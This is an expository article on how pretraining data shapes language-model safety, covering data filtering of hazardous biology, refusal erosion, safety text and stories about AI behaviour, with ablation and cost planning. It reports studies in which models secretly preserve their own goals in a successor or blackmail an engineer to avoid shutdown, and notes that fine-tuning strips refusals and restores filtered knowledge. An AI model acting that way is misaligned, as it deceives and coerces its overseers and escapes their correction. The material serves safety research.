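Many developers still remove offensive text. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering sexual and other unsuitable content from the pretraining corpus and addressing safety again in post-training. Developers can instead keep the text and label it, so that the model can learn to recognise toxicity without treating it as normal.

The simplest label is a sentence or number attached to each training text. One method adds the text's Perspective score, and another adds a statement that the post is or isn't toxic. Users start their prompts with the label for harmless text. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, these methods lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4, the score of the clean model without labels, to 22.0 and 19.0. On RealToxicityPrompts they barely helped, lowering toxicity from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. They also raised loss by more than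 0.1, perhaps because the labels made the training text less like ordinary language.

Maini and colleagues instead inserted copies of a warning marker at random places in each unsafe passage, equal in number to 5% of the passage's length. When the trained model writes, it keeps several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Because the model has learned to associate the marker with unsafe text, this helps it avoid writing such text.

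The model pretrained with markers complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning. A model that saw the markers only during instruction tuning complied with about 30%. Early markers therefore seem to last better than late ones, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing. The first model also appears to have trained on rewritten versions of harmful pages and on examples of refusals, which reduced compliance to 20% even without markers.

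Labels are also only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them. If it labels harmless text about gay people as toxic, a model trained to avoid text with that label may learn to avoid the subject.

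## Does removing dangerous knowledge still work in larger models?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals. Some developers therefore try to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge by removing documents that teach, for example, weapons-related biology from the training data. If this works, anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to teach it. Filtering is better suited to removing technical knowledge than toxic language, because technical knowledge is precise and comes from relatively few documents.

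Small models are poorly suited to testing such a filter because they know too little about the subject to lose much. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary FineWeb text did poorly on biomedical benchmarks. A proxy model could therefore score at chance whether or not the filter worked. They switched to the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu.

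### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a mid-training stage. They used a language model to extract keywords from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be misused, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the keywords. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of the pretraining set and 9.4% of the mid-training set. A looser version used a classifier to review the flagged mid-training documents and removed only 5.0% of that set. Even with the classifier reviewing both stages, filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

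The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of harmless questions about related biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

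| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict in pretraining, looser in mid-training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the models down to about chance when each answer was scored separately. When the options were shown together, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because comparing the options still gave them clues. Nearly all of the looser filter's apparent gain in general ability comes from one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

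The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking and left the filtered models' scores unchanged, so a comparison made before fine-tuning could have favoured the less durable method.

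### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtering can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models resist using supplied information, and adding it to filtering gave better protection against several attacks. No combination of defenses withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage.

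*Deep Ignorance* points out that someone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This is a reasonable reply when the question has a simple factual answer, but it is weaker when the user needs help combining or applying search results, which a more capable model will do better. O'Brien, the paper's joint lead author, has since argued that a robust safeguard must also prevent a model from reasoning about dangerous information in its prompt.

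### Removing words instead of documents

When a harmless document contains a few sentences of medical advice, a document filter must keep or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to label individual tokens. In one version, the model processes the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. For the same drop in medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

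They express the effect of a filter as a slowdown in training. If a filtered model trained with compute C has a loss of L on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs compute C₀(L) to reach the same loss, the slowdown is

S = C/C₀(L).

S grew with model size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest models, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for replacing tokens with a placeholder.

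At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered documents therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion/√30, or 330 million, parameters. With the token filter, it matched an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series is larger than that, so the figure of 7,000 appears to rely on extending the unfiltered models' curve beyond the measured range.

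Other tests support the direction of the result. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but kept their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine. The earlier refusal experiment showed that they also still responded to alignment training. Small token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at recognising medical text, but this gap closed as the models grew.

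### A growing gap, but not a growing ignorance

Two later studies also found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with and without specialised text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on everything else. The proposed explanation is that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, which filtering can remove.

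The other study used protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made a statistically significant difference to how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. An ablation with only the smaller models would have suggested that the filter had no effect on this ability.

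These results measure how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one of the same size. Larger filtered models can still contain more knowledge of the removed subject than smaller filtered ones, and Roland and colleagues confirm that theirs did. If training compute grows 100-fold and the slowdown rises from 30 to 300, filtering has become ten times as effective by this measure, but the filtered model matches an unfiltered model with ten times the compute of the one it matched before. Filtered models also improved with size in the protein experiment, though more slowly than unfiltered ones. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.071 with filtering and by 0.196 without it.

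For safety, the model's absolute level of dangerous capability matters more than the gap, because a developer wants to know whether the finished model can give meaningful help with something dangerous. None of these scaling experiments measured that.

### How much training restores the knowledge?

A filter can have a larger effect in larger models without being harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of FineWeb-Edu and counted how many tokens of medical papers a model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They compared document and token filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, and with their own method. Their method filters documents and, every 50 training steps, adjusts the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text.

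| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then unlearning | Document filter with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Document filtering became no harder to undo as models grew. Token filtering improved a little, though the largest model used a stricter token filter than the others. Suppression made the knowledge much harder to restore and had little effect on general loss, but it raised loss on biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* had tried a related idea, adding false biology documents to mid-training, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

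The 100,000 tokens here aren't directly comparable to the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments set different targets. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, which takes much less text than learning enough facts to pass an exam. The comparison model had also trained on educational web pages, so a few medical papers may have been enough to match it on that kind of writing.

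Restoring the knowledge costs little in either case if the right text is available. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Restoring the lost performance of their own 3-billion-parameter protein model cost $47 to $79 and used under half a percent of its pretraining compute. The cost rose with model size, but the 650-million- and 3-billion-parameter models both needed roughly a billion tokens, and the larger one cost more mainly because it uses more compute per token.

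Collecting suitable text may be the larger obstacle. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous text would be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. Protein sequences are easier to obtain, so filtering them out probably offers less protection.

### What developers have published

Several large developers have said they filter harmful content from pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the documents published with models often omit the amount of data filtered.

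The most detailed published experiment is from Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained what they call a medium-sized model. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the model's 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Scores on benign tests did not drop significantly. The experiment did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

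Chen and colleagues also found that a filter is hard to judge before training a model on its output. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate classifier on synthetic test documents. But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, hazardous knowledge in the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents.

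An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse later gave a less favourable account, saying that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had little effect and that removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful for science. Anthropic instead chose to rely on classifiers that screen prompts and answers. The employee gave no measurements, so outsiders can't tell whether better filters would have changed the decision.

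Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it gives every user the same restricted model. It describes an alternative from Roland and colleagues that stores each sensitive subject in a separate module that the developer can delete. In experiments, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic had not used the method in any production model and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be inseparable from general knowledge.

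### Could a larger model fill in the gaps?

A capable model might work out the removed facts from the science left in its training data, or learn them from the few documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that language models can combine scattered pieces of training data into general knowledge, and asks whether unsafe abilities could emerge from documents that passed a filter. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

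Documents that the filter misses matter even in small models. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, so the filter treated any sensitive text in that half as harmless. The filtered model ended up with the same loss on the removed subjects as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. With removable modules, the figure was 60%, perhaps because a module that had begun to specialise also absorbed the unlabelled text on its subject.

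The measured trend still favours filtering, at least relative to unfiltered models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in all three scaling studies, whereas it should have narrowed if larger models were already making up for the missing text. Rathi and Radford accept that it could narrow again in much larger models. They argue that filtering would be useful even then, because a model that has to work out dangerous information step by step gives a monitor more chances to notice.

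Only larger experiments can show whether the trend continues. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research have wanted to run a scaling study of filtering but have lacked the compute. The largest language model in the scaling studies above had 5 billion parameters and was trained with about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The largest training run to date used more than 160,000 times as much compute, according to the estimate Mohri and colleagues give.

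## Does text about safety and AI change how safety training takes hold?

Filtering pretraining data limits what a model knows, but whether the model refuses a harmful request depends mostly on post-training. SFT usually includes examples of refusals. The next stage often rewards helpfulness or correct answers instead, and the model then starts to comply with requests it used to refuse. How much this happens depends partly on the last text the model was trained on before SFT, even when tests of the SFT model show no difference.

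Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. The model had been trained on 49 billion tokens, and they trained each copy on another 500 million from a different source. One source was educational web pages, and another was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO, which rewarded helpfulness.

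After SFT, the web-text and safety-text models scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. To measure what happened next, Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion as

E = R_SFT − R_next,

where R is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses after each stage. The web-text model refused 89.5% of them after SFT and 57.3% after DPO, so its erosion was 32.2 points. The safety-text model started at 88.2% and ended at 64.2%, an erosion of 24.0 points. The difference between the two erosions, 8.2 points, is the protection that the safety text gave. Comparing only the final rates would give 6.9 points, because the safety-text model started slightly lower.

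Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other kinds of later training and with Pythia, another model family:

| Model and later training | Refusals lost, web text (points) | Refusals lost, safety text (points) | Protection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, DPO for helpfulness | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| OLMo 2, DPO on users' votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2, RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
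| OLMo 2, RL on arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Pythia, DPO for helpfulness | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

The safety-text model kept its refusals even though it learned the RL task about as well as the web-text model. After RL on greatest common divisors, it got 58.7% of new problems right, compared with 59.4% for the web-text model. The Pythia result is weaker evidence than the others because its two models already differed by almost 5 points after SFT.

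An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" near the beginning. A trained classifier agreed with this rule on 97% to 99% of answers, so the measure is probably sound. The size of the effect is less certain, because protection in the main DPO experiment ranged from 3.3 points on one set of harmful requests to 16.2 on another, which had only about 200 prompts.

### The safety text had to come last

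Mathematical pages and DCLM's web text gave no protection. Text about values and AI governance gave no consistent protection either, although it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text. Exposure to refusal phrases alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the model trained on safety text kept its refusals.

The synthetic educational text had nothing to do with safety, but after DPO the model trained on it refused about as often as the safety-text model. The difference was not statistically significant, though three runs per source are too few to show that the two are equal, and the educational text gave little protection on one of the three tests. Still, something other than safety content may account for part of the effect.

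To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues trained two models on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of DCLM text, in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the model trained on the safety text last and by 35.9 points in the model trained on it first. Training on the safety text earlier therefore gave no lasting benefit. In the music experiments by Feng and colleagues, by contrast, moving some of the data earlier made the skill last longer.

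### Small doses and unnecessary refusals

The protection nearly disappeared when the safety text was a tiny share of all the text the model was trained on. These figures include some test prompts that also appear in the safety text, so the first is slightly higher than the 8.2 points above.

| Tokens read before the final 500 million | Final text as a share of earlier text | Protection (points) |
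|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

The middle result is smaller than the 4.5-point variation between its runs. At 4 trillion tokens, both models still refused almost every request on one of the tests after DPO, which left little erosion to prevent. But a second experiment also suggests that the share matters. When training started from the 49-billion-token model, 50 million tokens of safety text still gave clear protection, while 5 million gave almost none.

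If safety text made up 1% of a 4-trillion-token run, it would come to 40 billion tokens. Lu and colleagues had 219 million tokens of distinct safety text, so a developer would need about 180 times as much or would have to repeat the same text heavily.

The safety-text OLMo model also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on average across four general benchmarks. When a classifier labeled the two models' answers as harmful or not, the results showed at most a weak difference. Refusal rates can differ without a clear difference in harm because a model can stop refusing and still give a vague or useless answer. The safety text therefore preserved the model's tendency to refuse, but there is little evidence that it made the model safer.

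### Safety text throughout pretraining

The idea of building safety into pretraining is older than these experiments. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained 124-million-parameter models on text in which a marker before each sentence showed whether a classifier had rated it good or bad. Training this way and then starting generation with the "good" marker lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

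Korbak and colleagues also compared marking the text throughout pretraining with marking it only in the second half. For personal information such as email addresses, the models produced 0.0013 items per character with markers throughout and 0.0018 with late markers. Marking throughout worked better, but it also gave the model twice as much marked text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of amount. They didn't test whether the benefit would survive further training for other purposes.

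Maini and colleagues, whose warning markers work in a similar way, also used 100 billion tokens of web text rewritten to explain the risks or history behind harmful pages. They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which one speaker declines a request and gives a reason, then turned those conversations into educational articles.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same material to study timing. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, they trained each model only on text that classifiers had rated safe.

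The best starting point depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest base and instruction-tuned models. The differences were clearest after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, when starting after 20% worked best. With a search that steers away from warning markers, starting immediately was best at all three stages. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling.

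An earlier start also meant more safety material in total. That can't fully explain the results, because more material didn't always make a model safer. The results are consistent with the finding that safety text has to come last, because every model that Sam and colleagues gave safety material kept receiving it until the end of pretraining.

With ordinary sampling, the models that received safety material from the start or after 20% of training complied with slightly more harmless requests than the others did, so the material doesn't always make a model refuse more of them. The model that received it from the start also had the highest average on general benchmarks, 37.2%, compared with 36.1% for the model that never received it.

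### Do stories about bad AI produce bad AI?

Fiction and safety research on the web contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might learn to expect AIs to behave this way, and then do so itself when told it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend.

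*Alignment Pretraining* tested the idea with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

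The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the current model's goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
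|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Adding them made no difference on those other scenarios. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so rates of 45% and 51% may reflect uncertainty more than a learned tendency to misbehave. The improvement after removing AI-related text is better evidence of harm, but that filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, so it may have changed other things too.

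All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. The pretraining data therefore still affected behaviour after post-training.

The model pretrained on extra bad examples had the worst score as a base model but did better than the ordinary model after post-training. A developer who tested only base models would have ranked the two models' corpora in the wrong order. The 4chan experiment produced a similar reversal with toxic language.

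Most of the benefit from good examples didn't require new pretraining. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training. Including ten times as many throughout training gave 13.2%. Models trained on the good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven general benchmarks.

These results come from one training run per corpus and from short questions with two answer options. A model that picks the right answer might still act differently when it has tools and a long task. The post-training included no RL, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, so it did little to teach the behaviour the scenarios tested.

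### Documents that describe the intended behaviour

Developers have started to use this approach deliberately during mid-training, by writing documents about how a model should behave and training the base model on them before SFT. One version, model-spec mid-training, is named after the specifications that set out how developers intend their models to behave. Chloe Li and colleagues, who developed it, found that the documents can influence how a model generalises from later fine-tuning.

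Anthropic published evidence from its own models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The main test places a model in a fictional company where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. They also trained it on stories about AI systems behaving well, none of which were about blackmail. After brief training on ordinary conversations, the model resorted to blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

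The improvement lasted through RL in a smaller Claude model. However, the RL tasks also rewarded harmless behaviour, so they reinforced what the documents taught. This result doesn't show that the improvement would last through RL that rewarded something else.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining in situations that safety training doesn't cover. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seemed to have shaped the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI.

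But later training can also be very effective. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma cut misbehaviour on a related set of tests from 22% to about 1%. The reasoning in the training examples also mattered. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on examples that only showed a model avoiding misconduct reduced the rate to 15%, while examples with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

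### When later training disagrees

This evidence may mean that pretraining gives a model lasting dispositions that post-training only partly changes. Alternatively, these dispositions may last only until later training favors different behavior.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility with an invented job. A model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

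Both models were then fine-tuned on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. The documents determined what each model learned from these examples. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. But in conversation, the charter model could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so a test that only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

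This test was demanding because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so the 164 new ones were the only fine-tuning evidence about which motive was right. But real post-training data could easily contain a few examples that reward the wrong thing, and developers may not notice them.

The documents also had limited influence on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the seven charter rules, the 110-billion-parameter model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model whose training data never included the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the documents described these two rules without giving examples of an AI following them.

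The type of later training mattered too. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after RL without written reasoning. When models wrote out their reasoning, some quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), which found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear during reasoning training. That is a serious problem for the first reading, because developers now routinely train their strongest models to reason.

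The content of the later training explains most of the conflict between these studies. The benefit lasted in Claude when RL rewarded similar behaviour, and in *Alignment Pretraining* when post-training mostly dealt with other risks. It mostly disappeared in the trading task when a few examples directly opposed it. The experiment by Lu and colleagues falls in between, because neither DPO nor RL aimed to reduce refusals but both did. Safety text prevented only about a quarter of the loss from DPO. Pretraining text therefore seems to influence behaviour that later training leaves open, but to offer little protection against training that opposes it.

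The evidence for overwriting is also limited. It comes mainly from one artificial task, usually with one run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones they used.

Model size also makes it harder to test such documents with little compute. Refusal erosion appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model, but in the trading task a 4-billion-parameter model behaved the same way whether it was trained on 1 million, 5 million or 50 million tokens of the documents. A developer who tested them only on that model would have concluded that they had no effect.

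## How can data ablations be made to catch these effects?

Developers could use the small models they already train to catch many of the effects that an ordinary ablation misses. They would have to give each model the same short post-training and test it for more than benchmark accuracy. Catching effects that depend on model size takes more compute because it requires further pretraining runs.

### Continuing past the base model

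Lu and colleagues built the later stages of such a test for their work on refusals. They used 100,000 SFT examples, 60,000 preference pairs for DPO and 4,000 problems for each RL task, and repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds. A developer could extend their design to the choice of a pretraining corpus as follows:

1. Sample each candidate corpus in a way that preserves duplicates and matches the full run's number of passes over each source. Plant the same invented facts and marked passages in every sample, at several copy counts, and hold some back for comparison. Remove any document that contains a test prompt.
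2. Pretrain at two or more sizes, such as 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and lower the learning rate towards zero by the end of every run.
3. Measure every outcome that a base model can show.
4. Give all the models the same SFT data, including ordinary conversations, worked problems and refusals of harmful requests. Try several learning rates for each model, then measure again.
5. Make two copies of each SFT model. Train one with DPO on preferences for helpful answers and the other with RL on problems that a program can check. Measure both.
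6. Fine-tune further copies on harmful examples and record how much training it takes to undo their refusals.
7. Repeat the comparison for the best two or three corpora with new seeds and a larger model.

The DPO and RL copies both start from the SFT model, so a developer can tell which stage caused a change. If the candidates differ only in the last text they train on before SFT, a control that skips this text is also useful. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the control's refusal fell by 37.8 points during DPO, 5.6 more than that of the model trained on extra web text, so even ordinary web text gave some protection.

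Lourie and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate in small runs cut the squared error of their predictions for larger models by 98%. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from small models. Results at two model sizes can therefore suggest a trend but can't show where one corpus overtakes another. If corpus B trails corpus A by three points at 300 million parameters and by one point at 1 billion, that is a good reason to test both at 3 billion, but weak evidence that B will overtake A.

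### What to measure and how to score it

The model sizes in this table are rough guides based on the experiments in earlier sections.

| Outcome | Score | Model size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful content | Accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's activations | About 1 billion |
| Refusal | Share of harmful requests refused | About 1 billion |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests refused | About 1 billion |
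| Refusal erosion | Refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after DPO or RL | About 1 billion |
| Resistance to harmful fine-tuning | Training tokens needed before the model complies with half of harmful requests | 1 to 2 billion, more for dangerous knowledge |
| Rare-fact recall | Loss and accuracy on planted facts at each copy count | Several sizes, because the threshold moves |
| Verbatim recall | Loss on planted passages compared with held-back ones, plus ROUGE-L | About 1 billion |
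| Long-document tasks | Recall, re-ranking and questions about books, after context extension and SFT | About 3 billion |
| Pass@k | Share of problems solved within k tries, before and after RL | 100 million for artificial problems, more for ordinary ones |

Scoring refusals takes little compute because they usually show in the first few words. Lu and colleagues generated 64 tokens per answer in their main tests, or about 110,000 tokens for all 1,720 harmful requests. Counting refusal phrases can mistake an answer that apologises and then helps for a refusal, so developers should check a sample with a trained classifier. When Lu and colleagues did this on five sets of prompts, the protection that safety text provided averaged 8.2 points by the classifier and 9.3 by phrase counting.

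Ablations should report refusal rates alongside erosion, because a model that refuses only 10% of harmful requests after SFT can lose at most 10 points, and that small drop would look like excellent protection.

Pass@k takes far more sampling. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c are correct, the usual estimate of its chance of success within k tries is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 128, the estimated chance of at least one success in 8 tries is 12%. For 500 problems with 1,000-token answers, 128 tries each come to 64 million tokens.

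### What the extra tests cost

Pretraining the example proxy, with 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens, costs roughly $300. Training takes 6N FLOPs per token, while reading or generating a token takes about 2N. DPO and RL usually also run a frozen copy of the model for comparison, which adds another 2N per token. These rules give the following estimates:

| Addition | Assumed size | Cost relative to pretraining the proxy |
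|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50 million tokens | 0.2% |
| DPO | 60,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens | 0.3% |
| Pass@128 at four checkpoints | 500 problems, 1,000-token answers | 0.3% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 305 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.2% |
| RL | 1,000 steps of 1,024 answers, 1,000 tokens each | 7% |
| Second model, 300 million parameters | 7.5 billion tokens | 9% |
| Long-context stage | 5 billion tokens | At least 20% |
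| Second pretraining seed | 25 billion tokens | 100% |
| Larger model, 3 billion parameters | 75 billion tokens | 900% |

Running the first four additions with three seeds and one RL run would add about 13% to the cost, or $40 per corpus. The planted passages cost almost nothing because they replace a tiny part of the ordinary text.

The estimate for SFT agrees with actual running times. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that early SFT experiments on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, took 30 to 90 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or 4 to 12 GPU hours. These experiments used up to 76 million tokens. A 100-billion-token ablation of the same model would take about 2,500 GPU hours at the speed of the main run, so even the longest SFT experiment would add only 0.5% to the ablation's GPU hours.

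The estimates for sampling and RL are probably too low, because a model generates answers one token at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently than training does. Ettinger and colleagues trained the SFT versions of their 32-billion-parameter model for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

SFT also takes a lot of compute when the examples contain long reasoning. Akter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 4.8 million examples. With solutions as long as those in their high-quality set, that implies at least 48 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as are used to pretrain the proxy. A test that uses little compute therefore needs short answers or far fewer examples, and it could miss benefits that depend on long reasoning.

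A developer can limit the total cost by using larger models only for the finalists. Screening twelve corpora at 300 million and 1 billion parameters, with all the post-training above except the long-context stage, would cost about $4,400. Pretraining two finalists at 3 billion parameters would add $5,400. By comparison, Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million. Developers already accept much larger testing budgets. The SmolLM3 team, for example, used 115,200 GPU hours on ablations, equal to 42% of its main run.

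### A base-model winner that loses

The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues shows how the later stages can reverse a decision. Suppose a developer compares a base model trained on C4 alone with one trained on C4 plus 10% 4chan text. The developer would choose C4 alone, because that model ties with the other on ordinary benchmarks and is 8.1 points less toxic on ToxiGen.

After SFT, the two models are too close in toxicity to justify changing the decision, but after DPO the model trained on the mixture is 11.4 points less toxic. It is also less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO, so the reversal doesn't depend on one set of prompts.

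The extended protocol would then require a check for side effects. A model can lower its toxicity score by refusing harmless requests or writing vague answers, and loss on web text would not necessarily reveal either. The developer would need to measure over-refusal rates and collect human ratings of the answers before acting on the result. Even if those results were good, a sensible next step would be to test a web corpus with a looser toxicity filter at 3 billion parameters, because 4chan differs from ordinary web pages in much more than toxicity.

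Finding the reversal was affordable. Each pretraining run took less than 12 hours on 16 H100s, so the twelve runs (six mixtures with two seeds each) took at most 2,304 GPU hours, or about $4,600 at $2 an hour.

### What open developers do now

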